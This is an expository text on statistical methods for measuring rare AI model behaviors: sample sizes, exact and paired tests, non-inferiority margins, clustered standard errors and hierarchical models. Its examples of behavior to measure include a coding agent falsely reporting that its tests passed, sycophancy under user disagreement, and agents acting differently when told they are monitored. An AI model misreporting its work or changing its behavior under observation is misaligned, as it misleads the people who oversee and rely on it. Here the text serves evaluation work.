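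| Old rate | New rate | Samples per model | Expected failures, both models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 65 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 71 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 471,000 | 71 |

The last column barely changes. When both rates are low, 1 − p is close to 1, and the formula reduces to

total failures ≈ 7.85 × ((p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂))².

The number of failures needed to compare two low rates depends only on the ratio of the rates. If the two models are equally bad, each failure is as likely to come from one as from the other, so the old model's expected share of 70 failures is 35, with a standard error of 4.2. If the new model's rate is half the old one's, the expected split is about 47 to 23, which is 2.8 standard errors from an even split. The thousands of samples without a failure add almost no information beyond making it possible to collect those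 70 failures. Detecting a smaller improvement takes far more failures, about 385 for a reduction of a quarter and 2,800 for a reduction of a tenth.

### Relative and absolute differences

Detecting a fall of one percentage point takes fewer samples when the starting rate is lower: about 39,200 per model at 50 percent, 13,500 at 10 percent and 2,300 at 2 percent. Detecting a halving takes only 55 samples per model at a starting rate of 50 percent, and more at lower rates.

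Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions came from a calculation that detecting a difference of three percentage points required 969. That is sensible for a test on which models score 60 or 70 percent. But if a behavior has a rate of 1 percent, the rate can't fall by three points, and a three-point rise would quadruple it.

The scale on which the test compares the rates matters much less. *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* gives a separate formula for comparing log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is close to comparing ratios when rates are low. For rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, this formula gives about 4,860 samples, only 4 percent more.

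### Tests for a handful of failures

The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is adequate for 70 failures but not for five. Suppose an old model fails four times in 1,000 samples and a new one never fails in 1,000. The usual test gives a difference of 2.002 standard errors and a p-value of 0.045. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates are equal. But if the rates are equal, each failure is equally likely to come from either model, so all four would come from the same model 12.5 percent of the time. The p-value should therefore be about 0.125.

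Fisher's exact test takes the total number of failures as given and computes the probability of each way of dividing them between the models. With 1,000 samples per model, five failures in one model and none in the other give a p-value of 0.062, and six against none give 0.031. No result with fewer than six failures in total can therefore be significant at the 5 percent level.

This makes the test conservative, so its false positive rate is below the nominal 5 percent. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* attributes this mainly to discreteness. Failures come in whole numbers, so the p-value jumps from 0.062 to 0.031 with nothing between. One remedy is the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Five failures against none then give 0.031, but the false positive rate can slightly exceed 5 percent. Another remedy is an unconditional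 exact test, which does not treat the total number of failures as fixed. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* describes these tests as generally less conservative and more powerful than Fisher's. A researcher who still uses Fisher's test needs about 5,070 samples per model instead of 4,670 to detect a halving from 1 percent.

### The minimum detectable effect

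Often the sample size is already fixed. Solving the formula for the difference instead of n then gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference the test would detect with the stated power. Smaller differences can still be significant, but less than 80 percent of the time.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) calculated minimum detectable effects for GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests. For SST-2, a GLUE test with 1,821 items, the minimum detectable effect was about 1.02 percentage points. Papers that claimed a new record on SST-2 reported an average improvement of 0.57 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46 percent of the published comparisons they collected had adequate power.

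With 520 samples per model and an old rate of 1 percent, the smallest detectable rise is to about 3.6 percent. No fall is detectable with 80 percent power using Fisher's test. Even if the new model never fails, the old one must fail at least six times for a significant result, which happens only about 42 percent of the time.

### The power of eight safety suites

Kaur made a similar calculation to check whether each of eight widely used suites of test prompts could detect a 50 percent reduction in failure rate, which Kaur describes as the improvement safety reports most commonly claim. For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons between a model with a 1 percent failure rate and one with a 0.5 percent rate, using one sample per prompt, and counted how often a one-sided test at the 5 percent level found the difference.

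| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | What the suite measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | Refusal of safe requests |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | Compliance with harmful requests |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | Compliance with harmful requests |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | Multiple-choice safety knowledge |

None of the eight suites reached 80 percent power, even with a one-sided test. XSTest had the lowest power and SafetyBench the highest. A two-sided test lowers power further, to about 15 percent for AdvBench. Reaching 80 percent would take 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test or 4,670 with a two-sided test. At a failure rate of 8 percent, four of the eight suites had adequate power.

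These figures reflect only the size of each suite. Kaur assumed the failure rates from sparse published estimates and applied the same ones to every suite. This is a deliberate simplification, and Kaur acknowledges that a 1 percent rate of refusing safe requests and a 1 percent rate of wrong quiz answers are different quantities. A suite with low power to compare two models can still put an upper limit on one model's failure rate. For example, a run on AdvBench with no failures rules out a failure rate of 1 percent, although the same suite would usually miss a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

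The simulation also treats the two models' results as independent. In practice, both models usually answer the same prompts, and a better analysis can use this overlap.

### Running both models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, each prompt has one of four outcomes: both fail, neither fails, only the old model fails or only the new one does. The first two outcomes don't show which model fails more often. McNemar's test, from 1947, therefore uses only the discordant prompts, on which exactly one model fails, and checks whether they split evenly between the two models. In an example from *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two methods answered the same 200 questions and differed on 35, 18 in one direction and 17 in the other. The minimum detectable effect was 8.3 percentage points.

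If d is the share of discordant prompts, the required number of prompts is

n = 7.85 × (d − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (p₁ − p₂)².

Pairing helps when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, because shared failures reduce d. For a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent:

| Share of the new model's failures that the old model shares | Discordant prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (chance overlap) | 1.49% | 4,670 |
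| Half | 1.0% | 3,130 |
| All | 0.5% | 1,560 |

On capability tests, pairing often greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons among five open models on four standard tests and found that pairing reduced the required number by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80 percent power. Kotawala also warns that some common sample-size calculators return a figure that covers the variance of only one model. A user who multiplies that figure by one minus the correlation, to allow for pairing, gets about half the correct number (515 instead of 1,028 in one example).

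Pairing saves less when most prompts never trigger the behavior, and even those that can may do so only occasionally. A prompt on which neither model fails is uninformative in any design, so 1,000 prompts at these rates yield at most about 15 discordant ones. Suppose 5 percent of prompts are risky, the old model fails 20 percent of the time on those prompts and the new one 10 percent, and neither ever fails on the rest. The average rates are again 1 and 0.5 percent. Both models are vulnerable to the same prompts, but with one sample each they rarely fail on the same one, so pairing reduces the requirement only from 4,670 prompts to 4,070.

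Pairing helps more when each prompt is sampled several times, because the average over those samples shows more reliably which prompts are risky. With ten samples per prompt in the same example, a paired analysis needs about 540 prompts and an unpaired one about 1,140. The paired design then takes 5,400 samples per model, which is more than it takes with one sample per prompt, so it suits a researcher who has few prompts but enough computing time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports a similar pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The difference needed for significance was typically about 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated samples.

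When few prompts are discordant, small counts are a problem again. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares several versions of the test and advises against the exact conditional version, the paired counterpart of Fisher's exact test, because it has poor power. In a medical study with 21 matched pairs, the exact conditional version gave a p-value of 0.070, while the mid-p version gave 0.039.

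Pairing can also reduce grading work. Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that when two models give the same answer, their scores are equal whatever the correct answer is, so people need to grade only disagreements. In Balachandran's experiments, this reduced the median number of graded items from 2,906 to 327 for updates that needed grading. The theory covers fixed answers such as class labels but not open-ended text that a judge must assess, which is what most safety tests produce.

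### Choosing the difference to plan for

Researchers who take the formula's difference from a small pilot study risk choosing too small a sample. Suppose a pilot with 200 samples per model finds four failures in the old model and one in the new. The observed rates are 2 and 0.5 percent, and the formula gives about 860 samples per model to detect that difference. If the true rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, a study of that size has only 22 percent power. Pilots that look promising enough to follow up also tend to exaggerate the effect.

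A better basis is the smallest difference that would change a decision. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for studies of whether AI helps people do harm, recommends planning for the smallest effect of safety concern. It also recommends 95 percent power instead of 80, since missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. Detecting a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent then requires about 7,730 samples per model instead of 4,670. A pilot is still useful for estimating the old model's rate and how often the two models fail on the same prompts.

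Standardized effect sizes can hide how large a change a study can detect. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested whether models change their judgments when a user disagrees. With 200 statements per condition, the study had 80 percent power to detect effects of at least h = 0.28, where h is Cohen's measure of the difference between two proportions. An effect of that size could be a rise from 50 to 64 percent or from 1 to 5.7 percent. A similar study of a behavior that occurs 1 percent of the time would therefore probably miss even a tripling to 3 percent.

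Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the observed difference after a study, because a difference that happens to be large will make any study appear to have had high power.

### Showing that a new model is no worse

Before a release, developers often want to know that an update has not made a behavior more common. Finding no significant difference does not establish this. If the rate has doubled from 1 to 2 percent, a test with 200 samples per model finds no significant difference about 87 percent of the time. A smaller test is even more likely to find none, so treating this result as a pass gives developers an incentive to collect less data.

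A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof, because its null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least a chosen margin. To reject that hypothesis, the developer must show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compared this test with the rule "release unless harm is detected" in a simulation. The model was tested on 32 slices, such as languages or groups of customers, with 512 examples in each. On one slice it was 2.2 points worse, just beyond the permitted 2 points. The "release unless harm is detected" rule released it in 99.7 percent of trials, compared with 2.6 percent for the non-inferiority test.

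The same formula gives the sample size, with the distance between the true difference and the margin in the denominator. If both models fail 1 percent of the time and the margin is half a percentage point, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about 4,900 samples per model for 80 percent power. If the new model's true rate is 0.8 percent, about 2,250 per model are enough.

The margin must be fixed before anyone sees the data, and one that suits comparisons of accuracy can be too wide for rare behaviors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 percentage points for accuracy. If the old model's failure rate were 0.1 percent, a new model could fail almost 21 times as often and still be within that margin. A margin stated as a ratio, such as "no more than 1.5 times the old rate", avoids this problem but requires a larger sample as the rate falls.

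### Testing many behaviors at once

A safety report may cover dozens of behaviors. If a developer compares two identical models on 20 independent behaviors at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. With the Bonferroni correction, each of the 20 tests uses a level of 0.25 percent, and the number of samples needed to detect a halving from 1 percent less than doubles, from 4,670 to about 8,890 per behavior. For 40 comparisons, Kotawala calculates that the required number of samples increases by a factor of 2.11.

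Corrections less strict than Bonferroni keep more findings. Jittham tested six models separately and, without any correction, found a significant effect in five. The p-values were 0.002, 0.003, 0.012, 0.015, 0.029 and 0.126. Bonferroni requires each to be below 0.0083, which leaves two. Holm's method starts from the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold after each significant result. It keeps four and gives the same protection against any false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits only the expected share of false positives among the findings and keeps all five. Jittham reasonably defended not correcting on the grounds that the main hypothesis was tested once, on all models together, and the separate tests were exploratory.

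*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues for lenient corrections for multiple comparisons in safety work, because strict ones can hide real risks, and asks researchers to report both raw and corrected p-values. A lenient correction is reasonable when a finding leads to further investigation. A developer who tests 20 behaviors and wants to advertise the only one that improved should use a strict correction.

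A release rule that requires a model to pass a separate non-inferiority test for every behavior needs no correction for multiple testing. Zhang and colleagues explain that an unacceptable model is worse on at least one behavior, and it passes the test for that behavior at most 5 percent of the time. However, the rule reduces power. A good model with an independent 80 percent chance of passing each of ten tests passes all ten only 11 percent of the time. Searching among candidate models does require a correction. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on the same data and released any that passed, they released a harmful one in 97.5 percent of trials, compared with 3.0 percent after correction.

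### A worked plan

Suppose a developer has trained a new coding agent to stop falsely reporting that its tests passed. Judging from past logs, the old agent does this in about 1 percent of tasks. The estimand is the average per-sample rate over the kind of tasks users submit, so the developer draws tasks at random from those logs and runs each agent once on every task drawn. If many tasks came from the same few projects, the developer would have to multiply the required number of tasks by the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance.

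The training slows the agent down, and the developer decides that only a halving would justify this. The study also compares four other behaviors, so each two-sided test uses a level of 1 percent, for which zₐ is 2.58. The developer wants 90 percent power, for which zᵦ is 1.28. The formula gives

n = (2.58 + 1.28)² × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.005² ≈ 8,900,

which the developer rounds up to 9,000 tasks. Both agents receive the same tasks, but the plan assumes no saving from pairing because nobody yet knows how often their failures coincide.

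The old rate is only an estimate, so the developer checks the power at other values. If the old rate is 2 percent, the power to detect a halving is above 99 percent. If it is 0.5 percent, the power is 57 percent, and restoring it to 90 percent would take about 17,800 tasks. The developer could first run the old agent alone on a few thousand tasks to narrow the range. If the budget covered only 3,000 tasks, the study could reliably detect only a fall from 1 percent to about 0.22 percent or lower, and the developer would have to decide whether an improvement that large was plausible enough to test.

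Before the first run, the developer records the number of tasks, the grading rule, the five behaviors and the choice of a mid-p McNemar test. The grader does not see which agent produced a report. If the plan's assumptions hold, the old agent will make about 90 false reports and the new one about 45. The 99 percent confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 0.17 to 0.83 percentage points if pairing does not narrow it. If the difference is not significant, the developer publishes the counts and the interval, which may still include a halving of the false-report rate.

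## Repeated samples and related prompts are not independent

A researcher can collect 1,000 samples by running 1,000 prompts once each or by running 20 prompts 50 times each. If the average per-sample rate is 2 percent, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points for either design. This can be far too small for the second design, because the result depends heavily on which 20 prompts the researcher chose.

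### Variation between prompts and within them

Let pᵢ be the per-sample rate on prompt i, and p the average rate over the population of prompts. One sample from a randomly chosen prompt has a variance of p(1 − p), which splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first part is the variance between prompts, which comes from differences in their rates. The second is the variance within prompts, which comes from chance differences among samples from the same prompt. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total that lies between prompts:

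ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (p(1 − p)).

ρ is 0 if all prompts have the same rate, and 1 if some prompts always trigger the behavior and the others never do. Once one sample has shown the behavior, a second sample from the same prompt shows it with probability p + ρ(1 − p). If p is 2 percent and ρ is 0.3, that probability is 31 percent. For rare behaviors, ρ is therefore roughly the probability that a second sample shows the behavior when the first one did.

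Now suppose a study has J prompts with m samples each. (Survey researchers usually write m for the size of a cluster.) More samples per prompt reduce only the within-prompt variance, while more prompts reduce both parts. The variance of the measured rate is therefore

(Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / m) / J.

Replacing the two parts with ρ × p(1 − p) and (1 − ρ) × p(1 − p) turns this into

p(1 − p) / (Jm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

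The last factor is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. Dividing the total number of samples by the design effect gives the effective number of samples. For a rate of 2 percent and ρ = 0.3:

| Design | Design effect | Effective number of samples | Standard error (points) |
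|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 sample each | 1 | 1,000 | 0.44 |
| 500 prompts, 2 samples each | 1.3 | 769 | 0.50 |
| 100 prompts, 10 samples each | 3.7 | 270 | 0.85 |
| 20 prompts, 50 samples each | 15.7 | 64 | 1.75 |

However often the researcher repeats a prompt, its samples are worth at most 1/ρ independent samples. That limit is 3.3 here, so 20 prompts are worth at most 67 independent samples. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) found values of ρ between 0.41 and 0.61 in logs of two models attempting each of many math problems 10,000 times. For estimating a model's average score, the 10,000 attempts at one problem were worth about two independent samples.

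This limit applies only to claims about a population of prompts. Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between separate sessions once the problem was held constant. For a claim about the 20 prompts themselves, only the within-prompt variance matters, and the standard error in the last row falls to 0.37 points, below the binomial figure. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. An interval that treated all the runs as independent was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99. In their simulations, this nominal 95 percent interval contained the population average only 60 to 72 percent of the time.

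### Estimating the correlation

Across the 16 models, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, because a model usually solved a problem on every run or on none. These figures come from capability tests and may not apply to rare behaviors. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which measured how often language models name particular people, ρ was 0.258. With 20 samples per prompt, the study's 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

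Estimating ρ requires at least two samples from some of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three samples per prompt. In their data, a pilot of that size on half the problems predicted ρ for the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

A pilot gives a less precise estimate of ρ when the behavior is rare. With 500 prompts, two samples each, a 2 percent rate and ρ = 0.3, the expected result is 20 hits and only about three prompts on which both samples are hits. It would not be unusual to get one or six such prompts instead, which would give an estimate of about 0.08 or 0.59. It is safer to plan for a range of ρ values.

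### The clustered standard error

Miller recommends a standard error that does not require a separate estimate of ρ. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from the score of every sample.
2. Add up these deviations within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the total number of samples.

Suppose 20 prompts with 50 samples each produce 20 hits, of which 14 come from one prompt, four from another and two from a third. At the average rate of 2 percent, each prompt would have one hit. The three prompts differ from that by 13, 3 and 1, and the other 17 each differ by −1. The squares of these differences add up to 169 + 9 + 1 + 17 = 196. The square root is 14, and dividing by the 1,000 samples gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, more than three times the binomial figure.

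The method works because squaring the sum of a cluster's deviations multiplies each deviation by every other deviation in the cluster. If the samples in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, these products are mostly positive and increase the standard error. If the samples are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of 9.3 and 3.5, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent questions, and MGSM's 2,500 gave about as much as 710. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

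When two models answer the same prompts, the same four steps apply to the differences between their scores. Multiplying each model's variance by its own design effect would be a mistake because, as *Who Gets Named* points out, shared prompts make a comparison between models more precise.

### Templates, paraphrases and translations

Different prompts can also be related. Safety researchers often produce hundreds of prompts by inserting different requests into a few templates or by paraphrasing a few originals. Kaur calculates that families of 25 related prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, which makes the effective sample size 29 percent of the number of prompts.

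The correlation can be much higher when software generates the questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about maintaining industrial equipment, derives an average of 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.90 and the design effect about 40, so the whole test provided about as much information as 130 independent questions. For a model scoring 75 percent, accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the three best models were no longer statistically distinguishable.

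Analysts therefore have to choose what level to cluster at. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends the unit of randomization, meaning whatever the researcher drew independently from the population. If a researcher draws 50 scenarios and writes ten versions of each, each scenario is a cluster. This also accounts for repeated samples of each version, since they fall within the same scenario. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them. In one of its test sets, this grouping reduced 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters.

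Using a statistical test to choose the level of clustering is risky. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, explains that such a test sometimes misses real correlation within the larger groups, and the analyst then uses standard errors that are too small.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

If new prompts are freely available, it is best to sample each prompt only once when estimating a population average. With a fixed total of Jm samples, the variance is proportional to 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is smallest at m = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this rule for comparisons between models. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reaches the same result for tests with AI graders and adds that repeated samples make sense once no new prompts are available.

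Good prompts usually do cost something, however. Suppose each prompt costs cₚ to write and check, and each sample costs cₛ to generate and grade. A budget B then pays for J = B / (cₚ + m × cₛ) prompts. Substituting this into the variance gives

p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) × (cₚ + m × cₛ) / B.

Multiplying out the two brackets leaves only two terms that depend on m: ρ × cₛ × m, which grows with m, and (1 − ρ) × cₚ / m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

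m = √((cₚ/cₛ) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

Survey researchers use the same formula to decide how many households to visit in each area. *Wealth-related inequalities of women's knowledge of cervical cancer screening and service utilisation* gives the formula as part of the design of the Demographic and Health Surveys.

Suppose a prompt costs $2, a sample costs 10 cents and ρ is 0.3. The formula gives 6.8 samples per prompt. With a budget of $1,000:

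| Samples per prompt | Prompts | Total samples | Effective number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 476 | 476 | 476 |
| 3 | 434 | 1,302 | 814 |
| 7 | 370 | 2,590 | 925 |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 746 |
| 50 | 142 | 7,100 | 452 |

Taking three samples per prompt instead of seven reduces the effective number of samples by only 12 percent, but taking 50 reduces it by about half. If each sample is a long agent run that costs as much as the prompt, the formula gives 1.5 samples per prompt, so one or two runs are enough.

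Zhou and colleagues calculated that, on their programming problems, repeated runs become worthwhile only when adding a problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs. Their five runs per problem would be optimal only if adding a problem took as many resources as about 88 runs. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by just 14 percent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar pattern on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Differences among questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, and using calls for new questions and wordings instead of repeats roughly halved the error.

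Miller is more favorable to repeats because he usually takes the set of questions as given. He advises taking enough samples per question that the within-question variance, divided by the number of samples, is much smaller than the variance between questions. If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two samples per question reduce the variance of the mean score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) applies his rule with a pilot of 100 random questions, each run ten times. This pilot may be too small for a rare behavior. If 1 percent of prompts can trigger it, 100 random prompts include none of them 37 percent of the time.

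### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature makes repeated answers more alike, but it often only moves the variation from within prompts to between them. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more probable answer, so it gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. The variance within questions falls to zero, but the variance between them triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

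The standard error with one sample per question is the same at both temperatures, but repeated samples at temperature zero do not reduce it. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran each of 225 short scenarios 30 times at temperature zero and got nearly identical answers. According to its analysis, treating the 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

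A lower temperature can also make a rare behavior disappear, as in the earlier example of a one-token answer. For one-token answers, Miller suggests reading the probabilities directly from the model, which removes the within-prompt variance without changing the behavior.

### Clean runs and the beta-binomial model

The design effect describes the variance of an average, which is not enough to calculate the probability of a clean run. That calculation needs the whole distribution of rates across prompts. The beta-binomial model assumes that each prompt's rate comes from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that the samples from each prompt are then independent. The average rate is α/(α + β), and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). As Bay and Yearick show, the probability that m samples from one prompt contain no hits is

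B(α, β + m) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. For J independent prompts, the researcher raises this to the power J.

With an average rate of 1 percent and ρ = 0.3, α is 0.023 and β is 2.31. Fifty samples from one prompt then have a 92.5 percent chance of containing no hits, and 20 such prompts have a 21 percent chance of producing no hits at all. If the 1,000 samples were independent, that chance would be 0.004 percent. The table gives the results for other values of ρ, along with the 95 percent upper limit after a run with no hits.

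| ρ | Chance that 20 prompts with 50 samples each are clean at a 1% rate | Upper limit after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 1.9% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 82% | 13.9% |

A clean run provides no information about ρ, because there are no hits to compare, so the researcher has to take a value from similar behaviors or report the limit for several values. New prompts improve the test more than repeats do. With ρ = 0.3, doubling the samples per prompt to 100 lowers the chance of a clean run from 21 to 15 percent, while doubling the number of prompts lowers it to 4 percent.

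Kaur warns against putting the effective number of samples into an exact binomial formula. In this example, the effective number is 64, so the formula would give a 53 percent chance of a clean run instead of 21 percent. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary exact limit alongside a limit from a beta-binomial or similar model. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found none that reported enough about clustering for readers to make this adjustment.

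Assuming a beta distribution can overstate the chance of detecting the behavior. Suppose 3.3 percent of prompts trigger the behavior 31 percent of the time and the rest never do. The average rate is still 1 percent and ρ is still 0.3, but 20 prompts with 50 samples each will show no instances of the behavior 52 percent of the time. Under the beta distribution, many more prompts have small but nonzero rates, which repeated sampling can pick up.

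### Few clusters and failures on a single prompt

Clustered standard errors are reliable only when there are many clusters of similar importance. With 20 prompts, the formula estimates the variance from 20 squared totals, and with a rare behavior one or two of these may account for most of the sum. A common correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with a value from the t distribution (2.09 for 20 clusters, 2.78 for five), but this may not be enough. In simulations with 50 equal clusters, *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) found that two common tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent often had actual rates above 6 percent.

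Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023) prove in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* that the usual methods can fail, even with unlimited data, if some clusters remain too large a share of the whole. A safety test in which one template supplies a third of the prompts may have this problem.

If all the hits come from one prompt, the clustered standard error is almost equal to the measured rate, however many samples the researcher takes. With 20 hits from one of 20 prompts, the measured rate is 2 percent, the standard error is 1.95 points and the interval runs from −1.8 to 5.8 percent. But with one prompt in 20 showing the behavior, the exact 95 percent interval for the share of prompts that trigger it is 0.1 to 24.9 percent. If those prompts all trigger it 40 percent of the time, as this one did, the average rate could be as high as 10 percent.

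If a test includes none of the prompts that trigger the behavior, the clustered standard error is zero and the confidence interval contains only zero. Suppose 2 percent of prompts trigger the behavior every time and the rest never do. A random set of 20 prompts then has a 67 percent chance of containing none that trigger it, so the nominal 95 percent interval covers the true rate in only about a third of tests.

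*Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends recalculating the result with each cluster left out in turn. In the earlier example with 14 hits on one prompt, leaving that prompt out lowers the measured rate from 2 to 0.6 percent. Reporting both rates shows readers how much of the result depends on a single prompt.

Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered standard errors gave intervals with poor coverage on small data sets. A Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model, which estimates the average rate and the variation between clusters together, had the right coverage at every size they tried. But as in their first simulation, the prior matched the simulated data, and it puts half its weight on values of ρ above 0.59. When one prompt holds all the hits, the data provide little information about ρ, so the interval may depend heavily on the prior. Drawing more prompts from the same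 population reduces that dependence, while repeating the original 20 barely does. Multilevel regression extends the Bayesian model to several levels of clustering.

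## Hierarchical models of prompts, seeds and models

A clustered standard error gives the uncertainty of one average. Researchers often also want to know how much of the variation comes from prompts and how much from tasks, or which prompts elicit the behavior. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel or mixed model, estimates variation at several levels at once.

### A logistic model from its parts

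The hierarchical model uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the rate p. Log-odds can take any value, so an analyst can add effects together without producing a rate below 0 or above 1. A rate of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 1 percent has −4.6 and 0.1 percent has −6.9. Subtracting 0.69 from the log-odds halves the odds, which nearly halves the rate if the behavior is rare.

Suppose a researcher tests an old and a new agent on many tasks, with several prompts per task, and tells the agent in half the runs that someone is monitoring it. The log-odds that a sample shows the behavior are

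β₀ + β₁ × new + β₂ × monitored + u(task) + v(prompt).

Here "new" is 1 for the new agent and 0 for the old one, and "monitored" is 1 in the runs with the notice. The β terms are fixed effects, which are single unknown numbers the researcher wants to estimate. The u and v terms are random effects. Each task has its own u and each prompt its own v, and we assume these are drawn from normal distributions with mean zero. The standard deviations of those distributions describe how much tasks and prompts differ, which lets the researcher draw conclusions about tasks and prompts outside the test.

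This example uses β₀ = −6.9 and, for simplicity, a single standard deviation of 2 between prompts. Without monitoring, the old agent shows the behavior 0.1 percent of the time on a typical prompt and 5.2 percent of the time on a prompt two standard deviations higher. If β₁ is −0.69, the new agent's rates on those prompts are 0.05 and 2.7 percent.

The old agent's average over all prompts is 0.64 percent, more than six times its rate on the typical prompt, because a few prompts with high rates dominate the average. Converting β₀ back to a percentage gives only the typical prompt's rate, so the analyst has to average the rates over the whole distribution of prompts to get the population average.

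### Partial pooling

A researcher could estimate each prompt's rate from its own samples alone, or assign all prompts the overall average. A hierarchical model produces an estimate between these two, closer to the average when the prompt has few samples. This method is called partial pooling, and the shift toward the average is called shrinkage.

The arithmetic is simplest with the beta-binomial model. If the rates across prompts follow a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 49, which has a mean of 2 percent, the estimated rate for each prompt is the same as if it had 50 extra samples containing one hit.

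| Prompt | Hits | Own rate | Overall average | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 0% | 2% | 1.7% |
| B | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% | 3.3% |
| C | 10 of 100 | 10% | 2% | 7.3% |

Prompts B and C have the same measured rate, but C has ten times as much data, so its estimate stays closer to that rate. The logistic model also pulls estimates toward the overall average, but on the log-odds scale, and the observed variation between prompts helps determine how far they move. *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy* found this pattern among transplant centers, where the model moved estimates most for centers with few patients or rare events. Partial pooling often reduces the total error across all groups, but it can make the estimate for an unusual group worse.

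### Nested and crossed factors

Each sample belongs to one prompt, so samples are nested within prompts, which may be nested within tasks. Models and prompts are crossed if every model answers every prompt. Crossing lets the analyst distinguish a model that misbehaves often from a prompt that makes every model misbehave. If each model had its own prompts, the analyst could not distinguish the two from the data. A Bayesian program would still print an estimate, but that estimate would come from the prior.

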